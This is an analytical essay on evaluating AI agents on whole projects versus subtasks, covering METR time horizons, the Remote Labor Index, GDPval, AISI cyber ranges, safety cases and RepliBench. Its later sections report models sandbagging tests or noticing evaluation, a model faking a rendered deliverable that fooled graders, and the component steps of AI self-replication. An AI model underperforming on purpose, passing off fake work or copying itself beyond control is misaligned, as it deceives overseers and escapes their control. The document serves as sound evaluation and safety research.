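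METR therefore requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that does not split trivially into independent parts. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR applies the same reasoning to searching a text of 10 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 17 weeks of full-time work, but many AI runs could each search a small part of the text.

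The rule excludes the long tasks for which subtask results best predict performance on the whole task. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may therefore do well on a set of sums that takes a person 17 hours.

Even for tasks that cannot be divided, the time people need is an unreliable guide to how difficult the tasks are for AI systems. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. But on a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of about 112 seconds and scored about 73%, while the best systems at the time scored just over 40%.

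People also spend some of their time on things other than the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Variation in this overhead may help explain why Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differed little in difficulty for AI.

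### Most of the sums or all of them

If an agent gets each sum right 99% of the time, it will get about 990 of the thousand right, and almost always more than 980. That may be good enough if someone can correct the few errors later. If all thousand must be right, the chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The agent would need to get each sum right 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of getting them all right.

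Errors in a bundle are still easier to repair than errors in a chain, because one wrong sum does not affect the next. Suppose the agent does every sum twice, and its errors are independent. Both answers to a given sum will be wrong only once in 10,000 times, so there is a 90% chance that none of the thousand sums is wrong twice. If only one answer is wrong, the two will disagree, and a person can settle which is right. This does not work for fixed gaps, because the agent may make the same mistake both times.

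### How fatigue affects people

A person who did the thousand sums in one sitting would probably make more mistakes towards the end. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

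Each half hour contained 12 double jumps. If misses were independent, the chance of catching all 12 fell from about 12% in the first half hour to 3% in the second. Most of the decline came early, so extending the first hour's trend in a straight line would have greatly overstated later errors.

Fatigue seems to have much smaller effects on some other kinds of work. *Cognitive Fatigue Influences Students' Performance on Standardized Tests* (Sievertsen et al., 2016) found that Danish schoolchildren's scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day that they took a test, which is less than one percentile point for an average pupil. A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised scores by 1.7% of a standard deviation. These figures concern time of day, so they do not isolate the effect of working longer on one task.

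Tired people may also skip steps they know how to do. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 4,000 hospital workers. The rate at which workers cleaned their hands when required fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. Compliance was higher after longer breaks between shifts. A test of whether the workers could wash their hands would not have predicted this decline.

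The right correction for human fatigue depends on the work and the breaks. For example, a project that takes a person 17 hours normally includes at least one night's sleep.

### Multiplying human error rates

Engineers have long combined error rates for the steps of a procedure to estimate how reliably people carry it out. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983) set out in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* for nuclear power plants. An analyst lists the steps of a procedure, assigns an error probability to each, adjusts these probabilities for the working conditions and multiplies them along each possible sequence of events.

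Suppose an experienced operator has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps. The product rule gives an 82% chance of a flawless procedure. THERP doubles the error probability for routine step-by-step work under moderately high stress, which lowers the chance to 67%. If a second person then checks each step against written instructions and misses 10% of errors, the chance that no error remains rises to 96%.

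THERP also adjusts for dependence between steps. If the usual error probability is p, the probability of a second error after a first is:

| Dependence between the steps | Probability of a second error | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Suppose an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance, and either valve alone can keep the plant safe. If the errors are independent, the operator forgets both valves once in 10,000 times. If they are highly dependent, this happens about once in 200 times. If the plant needs both valves open, though, high dependence helps slightly, raising the chance of getting both right from 98.0% to 98.5%. The same dependence can therefore make a backup much less effective while having little effect on a chain of steps.

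An evaluator of AI agents could borrow this structure but not the numbers. Many of THERP's probabilities rest on expert judgment, and they describe trained people following known procedures. Stress multipliers have no obvious equivalent for a language model, but checks and dependence between errors do, especially when the same model does the work and checks it.

### What people gain as they work

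People tire, but they also learn about the project. Kwa and colleagues describe two problems in METR's own software. A maintainer fixed the first in 5 minutes and an outside contractor fixed it in 81, both with full marks. The second took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and earned only a quarter of the marks. The maintainers had already spent a long time with the code, and their recorded times don't include this.

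The AI agents' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore corresponds more closely to a newcomer's work than to the work of someone who knows the project. An AI agent does not tire from one run to the next, but it starts each run as a newcomer unless earlier runs have left it useful notes.

Noticing that an approach has failed also helps in a long project. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs of two models that are now long out of date. They attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating actions that had not worked, compared with only 2 of o1's 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the comparison does not show that o1 was more inclined to give up.

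METR's tasks are a limited test of recovery, because very few penalize a single mistake and most take place in settings that change only when the agent acts. The agent also cannot consult anyone, whereas METR (2026) notes that most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year time horizon could complete a three-year project alone, or would need the feedback that an employee gets from a manager.

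People seem to combine some skills with little loss, as the crowd workers did on Alazraki and colleagues' questions, but those questions were too short to show how people perform over days or weeks.

### How human success falls with task length

People also fail METR's longer tasks more often. In the original study, they succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take seconds and 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. An appendix gives about 460 attempts at the longer tasks instead of 558, which would make that rate 62%.

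Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for people, using the same method as for AI models. The fitted curve gives people about a 74% chance of success on 15-minute tasks, 37% on four-hour tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues would have expected a horizon of around eight hours, because they had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They therefore reject a literal reading of the estimate, which would put o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, ahead of skilled professionals in 2025.

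The paper attributes much of the shortfall to the payment scheme. People earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so they could earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a difficult task for another. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, David Rein, one of the paper's authors, adds that some people got bored and others may never have used a tool that the task required. Rein argues that a success proves that someone can do the task in a certain time, whereas a failure may reveal little about the task.

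METR therefore bases task lengths only on successful attempts, but this can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half the people finish a task in four hours, and the other half would need 12 hours but give up after five. METR would record four hours, but the geometric mean would have been almost seven if everyone had finished. A model that completed the task would get too little credit.

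Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, could include failed attempts by treating a five-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. That would be right for someone who ran out of time but misleading for someone who lacked the necessary knowledge and would never have finished. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts lengthened models' horizons considerably.

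Selection also affects who attempted which tasks. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR, but warns that it could change the estimated doubling time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. Human data is scarcest for the longest tasks. In its expanded collection, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

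These problems make it very hard to say at what task length people become more reliable than a model. GPT-5's fitted curve is above the human one for tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and below it for longer ones. The curve METR first published for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost parallel to the human curve and stays above it for any practical length. But if better-motivated people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and did correspondingly better on shorter ones, they would be more reliable than Opus 4.5 on tasks longer than about 36 minutes.

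Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different objection to counting only successes. Multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take equally long for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR tries to leave expertise out of its measure and wants something closer to the number of actions a task requires, because models can answer very difficult questions and yet fail at ordinary jobs with many steps.

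### Why models fail on long tasks

The number of steps is only one possible reason for failure. Lawrence Chan, another author of METR's original paper, discusses five in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*:

- Long tasks are less well defined. A one-minute coding task may need only a ten-line function, while an eight-hour task involves design choices. A month-long task may also involve finding out what a client wants and writing code that others can maintain.
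- Long tasks require specialist knowledge. This may be a side effect of METR's rule, because many of the long tasks that cannot be divided come from fields such as cryptography. Chan doubts that it explains METR's results, since models know a lot about these fields.
- Long tasks have more steps, and each step carries some risk of a random failure. Chan thinks this is part of the explanation, but points out that the failure rate falls as tasks go on and that time horizons differ between fields.
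- Long runs take models into situations unlike those in their training, and earlier errors may lead to more errors.
- Long tasks require planning and the management of time and other resources. An agent can write a short script without a plan, but in an eight-hour machine-learning task it must decide which experiments deserve the remaining time and computing power. Chan considers this explanation neglected, and says models often persist with failing approaches.

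Chan also notes that developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, which could cause several of these weaknesses. The falling failure rate is only weak evidence against random failures, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it.

If models fail long tasks mainly because of random failures on individual steps, accurate success rates for those steps may be enough to predict success on the whole task. If they fail mainly because they lack judgment or planning, a list of well-defined subtasks can leave out the work they fail at. An evaluator could test for poor planning by giving the model a schedule in some runs of a long task, having it make its own in others, and comparing the success rates.

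### Replacing the worker partway through

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested measuring task length by what he calls a decomposed time horizon. METR compares a model with one person who works on the task from start to finish, whereas Greenblatt compares it with a team in which each person works for a fixed period and is then replaced. A model has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for a week. He caps the team's total working time at about 100 times what the task would normally take, because an unlimited supply of people could make the comparison meaningless.

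Three invented projects show how this differs from adding up human time. Each would take one person about 320 hours, or eight working weeks:

1. A city wants to sort 9,600 complaints about its buses by subject, at two minutes each. The work is divisible, and nobody needs to know what happened to the other complaints.
2. A company wants to convert a program from one programming language to another, a module at a time. One person can hand the work to another, who spends two hours reading the specification and test results before starting.
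3. A programmer is looking for a fault that occasionally makes a city's bus displays show the wrong arrival times. Each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Suppose a newcomer needs one hour to catch up for every ten hours of progress already made.

The total working time then depends on how often a new person takes over:

| Each person works for | Sorting complaints | Converting the program | Finding the fault |
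|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 320 hours | 322 hours | 320 hours |
| 40 hours | 320 hours | 338 hours | 634 hours |
| 8 hours | 320 hours | 428 hours | never finished |
| 1 hour | 320 hours | never finished | never finished |

If each person works for eight hours, the search for the fault stalls after 80 hours of progress, because each newcomer then needs all eight hours to catch up. To finish within the cap, each person must work for at least two minutes on the complaints, just over two hours on the program and just over 32 hours on the fault. These minimum periods differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, although the three projects are almost equally long when measured in human time.

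The comparison with people is less exact because AI systems can read a long written record much faster. Greenblatt thinks they may become especially good at leaving notes for one another and continuing unfinished work. If so, a model that could do a week's work at a time might greatly speed up AI research, even if it could not do a year's work alone. He also concedes that a decomposed horizon is harder to translate into practical effects, and that reporting ordinary time horizons for different groups of tasks may be simpler.

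The three projects also call for different tests. For the complaints, an evaluator can check a random sample. If the agent sorts 196 of 200 correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to 99%, so it should sort roughly 9,100 to 9,500 of the full set correctly. For the program, the evaluator should test the agent on single modules, starting from the specification and from code that earlier runs produced, then test whether the finished modules work together.

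An evaluator can stop some runs partway and give the files and notes to a fresh agent, while letting other runs continue from the same point with their full history. If the fresh agents succeed less often, the notes are missing something important, and tests that start from such notes will underestimate an agent that works without interruption. If they succeed more often, the full history was probably hurting performance more than helping it, and handing the work to a fresh agent may be the better way to run the project.

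## Trials of whole projects and what partial progress shows

An agent that takes over an unfinished project lacks whatever its predecessor learned but did not write down. Steve Newman, a co-creator of Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that this learning is a large part of the work. He points out that a programmer who finishes one piece of a large program also learns more about the existing code, and perhaps gains a handy way to test it. Twenty such small lessons may eventually lead the programmer to rethink the whole design. Separate agents that each do one piece and then forget it would not accumulate these lessons.

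Tests that start from prepared states leave out this learning. They can underestimate an agent that learns as it goes, as in the few cases where agents completed more of Jin and colleagues' bug chains by working continuously. They can also overestimate an agent that passes every test but never notices that its results together show the need for a different design.

### Small projects and large ones

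Newman also argues that large projects need skills that small ones don't, and compares two that he worked on. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for analysing the records that web applications produce, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. It ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one by one would have been hopeless. Engineers had to look through a month of incidents, spot a pattern and find one change to prevent a whole class of faults. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then years pursuing it. Newman thinks the habits that worked on Google Docs would often have hindered work on Scalyr.

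He quotes the opposing view from an unpublished forecast. On this view, planning, breaking a task down and correcting mistakes are general skills, and an agent that has them can do much longer tasks by applying them repeatedly. Going from one-week to two-week tasks should then be far easier than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, and an agent that can complete a month-long project might be ready for a project of any length.

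Newman's evidence is one engineer's experience of two projects that differed in more than size. Scalyr was hard partly because it required coordinating dozens of people, and copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily. Some valuable projects are also much smaller than Scalyr. A commenter on Newman's essay who researches language models estimates that the average project in that field takes three to four months.

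Epoch AI uses email to illustrate another obstacle. Language models write good emails in seconds, but people still write many of their own. To answer a message about a job, the writer has to know whether the person who received it wants the job and when they are free to talk. To follow up on a project, the writer has to know what people said in an earlier conversation. An evaluator can easily test the writing alone, but a useful reply depends on information from many other parts of someone's work.

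Being able to do every one-second task would not be enough for an AI system to automate the economy, because each task would still need context from many others, and it would be hard to tell which task had caused a bad result. Part of the difficulty is giving the system access to that context, rather than any lack of ability. It is simple to give an agent a calendar, but recording people's conversations for it raises privacy problems.

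### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already finished. The projects come from fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each has a brief, the necessary files and the professional's own work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and sometimes more than 100.

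Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could technically satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, a rate of 2.5%. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree 94% of the time.

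Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some work had more than one of these problems. The inconsistencies are the clearest failures of composition. In one example, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next, although each picture might have passed a test on its own. Poor quality, the most common problem, often arose simply because the agents could not do the parts well enough.

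Scores have since risen quickly. Less than a year after the index appeared, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Improvements to the agents' setup account for some of the rise since 2025. When the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Such changes can have a large effect. In the original study, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer by sight.

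The rise shows that agents can now finish many jobs that take a professional a day or more. It is weaker evidence that general planning skills carry over to longer work, because better drawing and 3D modelling would also have raised the scores. Long and short projects in the index often involve different kinds of work, so the fact that success rates did not fall as human completion times rose does not clearly favour the general-skills view. Agents still failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and took minutes over some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

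The index also doesn't test Newman's claim about very large projects. Its median project takes less than a hundredth of a person-year, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team. They also made sure the brief and files contained everything an agent needed, which removes most of the obstacle that Epoch AI describes. Lee notes that in ordinary workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded.

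Larger trials would be expensive. Lee estimated that timing one programmer on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Newman instead extrapolated from METR's time horizons. He calculated that going from two hours to 100 person-years would take about 16 doublings, which would end around 2035 if each took seven months, or in the early 2030s if each took four. The calculation assumes that the trend continues through the change in skills he describes, and METR's finding that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment is a reason to doubt that.

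### Comparison with GDPval

Models score far higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of separate professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

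Several models have results on both benchmarks, including GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.5, whose GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The difference between the two columns does not measure a composition gap, because GDPval's tasks are not parts of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, while the index has much more design, video and 3D work. GDPval's tasks are also substantial whole jobs, with a median of five hours in the graded set.

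Grading also differs between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's experts choose between unlabelled pieces of work, so a model can lose with work that a client would have accepted. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which work is the professional's and treat it as the standard to meet.

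If each project were a chain of independent tasks like GDPval's, then by the product rule GPT-5's two scores would imply about four tasks per project, since 0.39^4 is about 2%. GPT-5.5's scores would imply about 17, since 0.849^17 is about 6%. The projects were the same for both models, so the number of tasks alone can't explain both results.

GDPval gives some support to Epoch AI's account. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Win rates on GDPval were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily for longer tasks, whereas success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with task length.

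Results for newer models are harder to compare. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, reports GPT-6 Astra's score on an adapted version of GDPval as an Elo rating, which measures performance relative to other models. Such a rating cannot be compared with the percentage of projects that a client would accept.

To measure a composition gap, an evaluator would have to divide the projects into subtasks. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The evaluator could ask for the 3D model alone, then supply the professional's 3D model and ask for the pictures, and compare both results with attempts at the whole project. The same people should grade the subtasks and the whole project.

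They would also have to check that the parts belong together. On a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A grader who saw only the picture might well have passed it. Such fakes may partly explain why the Center for AI Safety's automated judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human graders found.

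### Simulated network attacks

Cyber ranges, which are artificial computer networks for testing attacks, record progress within each attempt as well as the final result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

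| | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 6 of 10 |

Both newer models did much better on AISI's separate cyber challenges than on the range. On the six challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 in every attempt at five. These challenges are not steps of the range, so the difference isn't a composition gap either. Still, an evaluator who used them to forecast full completions of the range would have been far too optimistic.

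By December 2026, two models could reliably finish a harder range, Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

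A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the results do not show how often they would have succeeded from the planned starting point. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes a British official warning that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

### What an average number of steps hides

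An average of 16 steps out of 32 is compatible with very different success rates:

| What happens in the runs | Average steps | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| Every run stops after step 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Each step has a 4.7% chance of ending the run | 16 | 22% |
| Half the runs fail at the first step and half finish | 16 | 50% |

An agent with the first pattern may have only one obstacle left or it may have sixteen. Nobody can tell, because it has never attempted the later steps. An agent with the last pattern can already do every step and needs only a better start or a second try. If runs leave at least one step undone on average, the share of runs that finish can be anywhere from zero to the average share of steps completed. For the first version of Mythos Preview, that range is 0% to 69%.

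Most of the improvement in its average over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total, and the three completed runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

Mythos Preview's first result on a second range, Cooling Tower, shows the problem of untested steps. The range focuses on industrial control systems, but the model got stuck in a section on ordinary computer systems. AISI pointed out that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished the whole range in 3 of 10 runs.

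Even knowing where runs stop may not be enough to tell why. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Starting new runs just before the difficult step would help separate the two explanations.

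Averages also depend on how the task is divided into steps. Splitting an easy first step into five would raise the score of every run that passed it, without bringing any run closer to finishing. Partial scores on a different set of tasks are an even weaker guide. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work graded against a list of criteria, and Fable 5.1 scored 61.5%, but Fable 5.2's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was more than twice as high. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by nine percentage points on AA-Briefcase but by only half a point on the index.

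### What to report instead

For a task with a fixed order, an evaluator should report how many runs reached each step and how many passed it. Suppose two agents each attempt the bus-lane job 20 times:

| Stage | Agent A: passed / reached | Agent B: passed / reached |
|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 20 / 20 | 10 / 20 |
| Clean the data | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| Fit the model | 0 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| Write the report | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

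Both agents completed two of the four stages on average. Agent A never produced a report, so its ability to write one is unknown. Agent B finished half of its trials, including every one in which it found the right data. A city could make good use of agent B by giving it the data. That plan relies on the transport assumption, because the files found in the ten successful searches may have been unusually tidy. The city should therefore first test the agent on the data it plans to supply.

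The evaluator should also record why each run ended. An agent may have run out of money or time, declared the work finished too early, or repeated a failed approach. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared its limit on the amount of text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have let some runs get further. An interruption unrelated to the agent, like the one that cut short a GPT-6 Astra run, belongs in a separate category.

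If no run gets past a particular obstacle, the evaluator can start more runs from a prepared state beyond it and report those runs separately from the full attempts.

The steps in a freelance project often have no fixed order, so counting them makes little sense. The evaluator can instead report how often each fault was the only reason for rejecting the work. A corrupted file may take a minute to replace, while a badly designed building may have to be redrawn from scratch.

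If a person will finish whatever the agent leaves undone, the most useful measure of partial progress is how much time it saves that person. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for GDPval on the pessimistic assumption that a professional reviews the model's work and, if it is not good enough, does the whole task from scratch. Reviewing the work took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task took 404. They estimated that trying GPT-5 once would make professionals about 12% faster overall, while trying the older GPT-4o would make them slower than working alone. The saving would be larger if professionals could repair unsatisfactory work. An evaluator could measure that saving by timing professionals as they finish a sample of the agent's failed projects.

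## How risk assessments reason from subtask results

Evaluators can test a model on an entire freelance project, but not on a real attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon, so assessments of such risks depend heavily on subtasks. Some assessors take failure at a necessary subtask as evidence that a model is safe to release. Others call for safeguards once a model passes the subtasks, even if nobody has seen it complete the whole task.

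### The inability argument

An inability argument, as defined in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), holds that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. Their template follows the safety cases that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use to argue that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer would proceed as follows:

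1. List the possible attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. Test at least the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that is no help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. Replace the real attack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
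4. Check whether the model raises the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so a score below the threshold on either set should be enough to dismiss the attack as a risk. This is the strongest form of the failure inference, because a low success rate at one compulsory step limits the success rate on the whole task, and the developer doesn't need the product rule. That limit may still be above zero, and a few failures don't rule out eventual success by an attacker who can keep trying.

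### When failing a part rules out the whole

Failing a subtask shows that a system cannot perform the whole task only if there is no way around that subtask. An attacker who buys a stolen password, for example, doesn't need to find a software flaw. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance. For the new kinds, they propose that the developer monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. But a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

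Testing only the easiest attacks also assumes that attacks that are harder for people are harder for AI. A model might be poor at tricking an employee over the phone, which a novice can do, but excellent at finding obscure flaws in code. It would fail the easy test but still be useful to a more skilled attacker.

The test must also draw out everything the model can do, so Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to improve the prompts, supply tools and train the model on examples until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government with a private collection of software flaws could use that collection to train the model better than the evaluators can. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin for this possibility.

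A model might also fail on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Researchers for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later confirmed that models could sandbag when told to. They also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning, unprompted, about underperforming, though a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Such suspicion makes a failed test weaker evidence of inability, even though it is not itself sandbagging.

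Finally, a model's failure on a subtask rules out the attack only if nobody else can supply the missing part. A model that cannot carry out an attack alone may still get a novice past the one step they are stuck on, and the novice can do the rest. The template therefore compares a person using the model with a more skilled person working without it. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers.

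Goemans and colleagues list two further weaknesses. Developers have a reason to choose tasks their model does badly on, and scores on separate sets of tasks may not reflect what the model can do when it combines the abilities.

### Precaution and the cost of errors

If a model passes the component tests, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the abilities they test. Passing doesn't show that the model can do the whole task, but a developer can add safeguards without believing that it can.

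The benefit depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. Unnecessary safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and that its filters will therefore block some harmless requests. The filters on Fable 5.2 still block most biology research tasks, which a different model answers instead, although Help Net Security reports about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1. A developer can measure this disruption and reduce it later, but wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could have irreversible consequences.

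Let p be the chance that the model can enable the dangerous task, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it can. Safeguards are worthwhile when pH is greater than C, or

p > C/H.

Suppose assessors start with a 2% probability that a model can enable the task. A model that can enable it passes every component test 95% of the time, and one that can't passes them all 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, passing every test raises the probability to 6%, and failing at least one lowers it to 0.15%. If the harm that safeguards would prevent is 100 times their cost, they are worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1%, so the developer should add them only if the model passes every test. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and safeguards are worthwhile even if the model fails.

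A dangerous model has a 5% chance of failing a component test anyway, because the attacker has another route or a helper, or because the test was weak. This chance keeps p above 0.1% after a failure. If assessors could reduce it to 0.5%, a failure would lower p to 0.015%, and the model would not need the safeguards. When the possible harm is very large, checking the conditions of the inability argument can therefore matter more than additional failed runs.

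In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that weak evidence of a potentially irreversible danger is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the danger. But they also warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

### RepliBench

RepliBench, which AISI introduced in April 2025, tests the components of autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to create and maintain copies of itself without human help. Its 20 evaluations cover four abilities:

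- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining computing power
- copying the model onto the new computers
- keeping it running there.

In one task, for example, the model has to pass the identity checks needed to access financial services. In another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

Uuk and colleagues read the original results as evidence that models fell short of what replication requires. AISI's later figures cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models in summer 2025, now more than a year old, did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and to maintain access.

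AISI concluded that models were getting better at the component tasks of self-replication but were unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It also warned that the tasks were simplified, so success on them did not guarantee success at the real ones.

The 60% is an average over different tasks, so an evaluator can't use it as a factor in the product rule. If a model did have a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, the rule would give a 13% chance of completing all four in one attempt. The true figure could be much lower if each action raised the risk of detection, or higher if the model could retry a stage without losing its progress.

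Failure at one component would not rule out replication either, because a model with freely available weights doesn't have to steal them, and a human accomplice could pass the identity check for the model. RepliBench therefore gives a stronger argument against replication by a model acting alone than against replication with a person's help.

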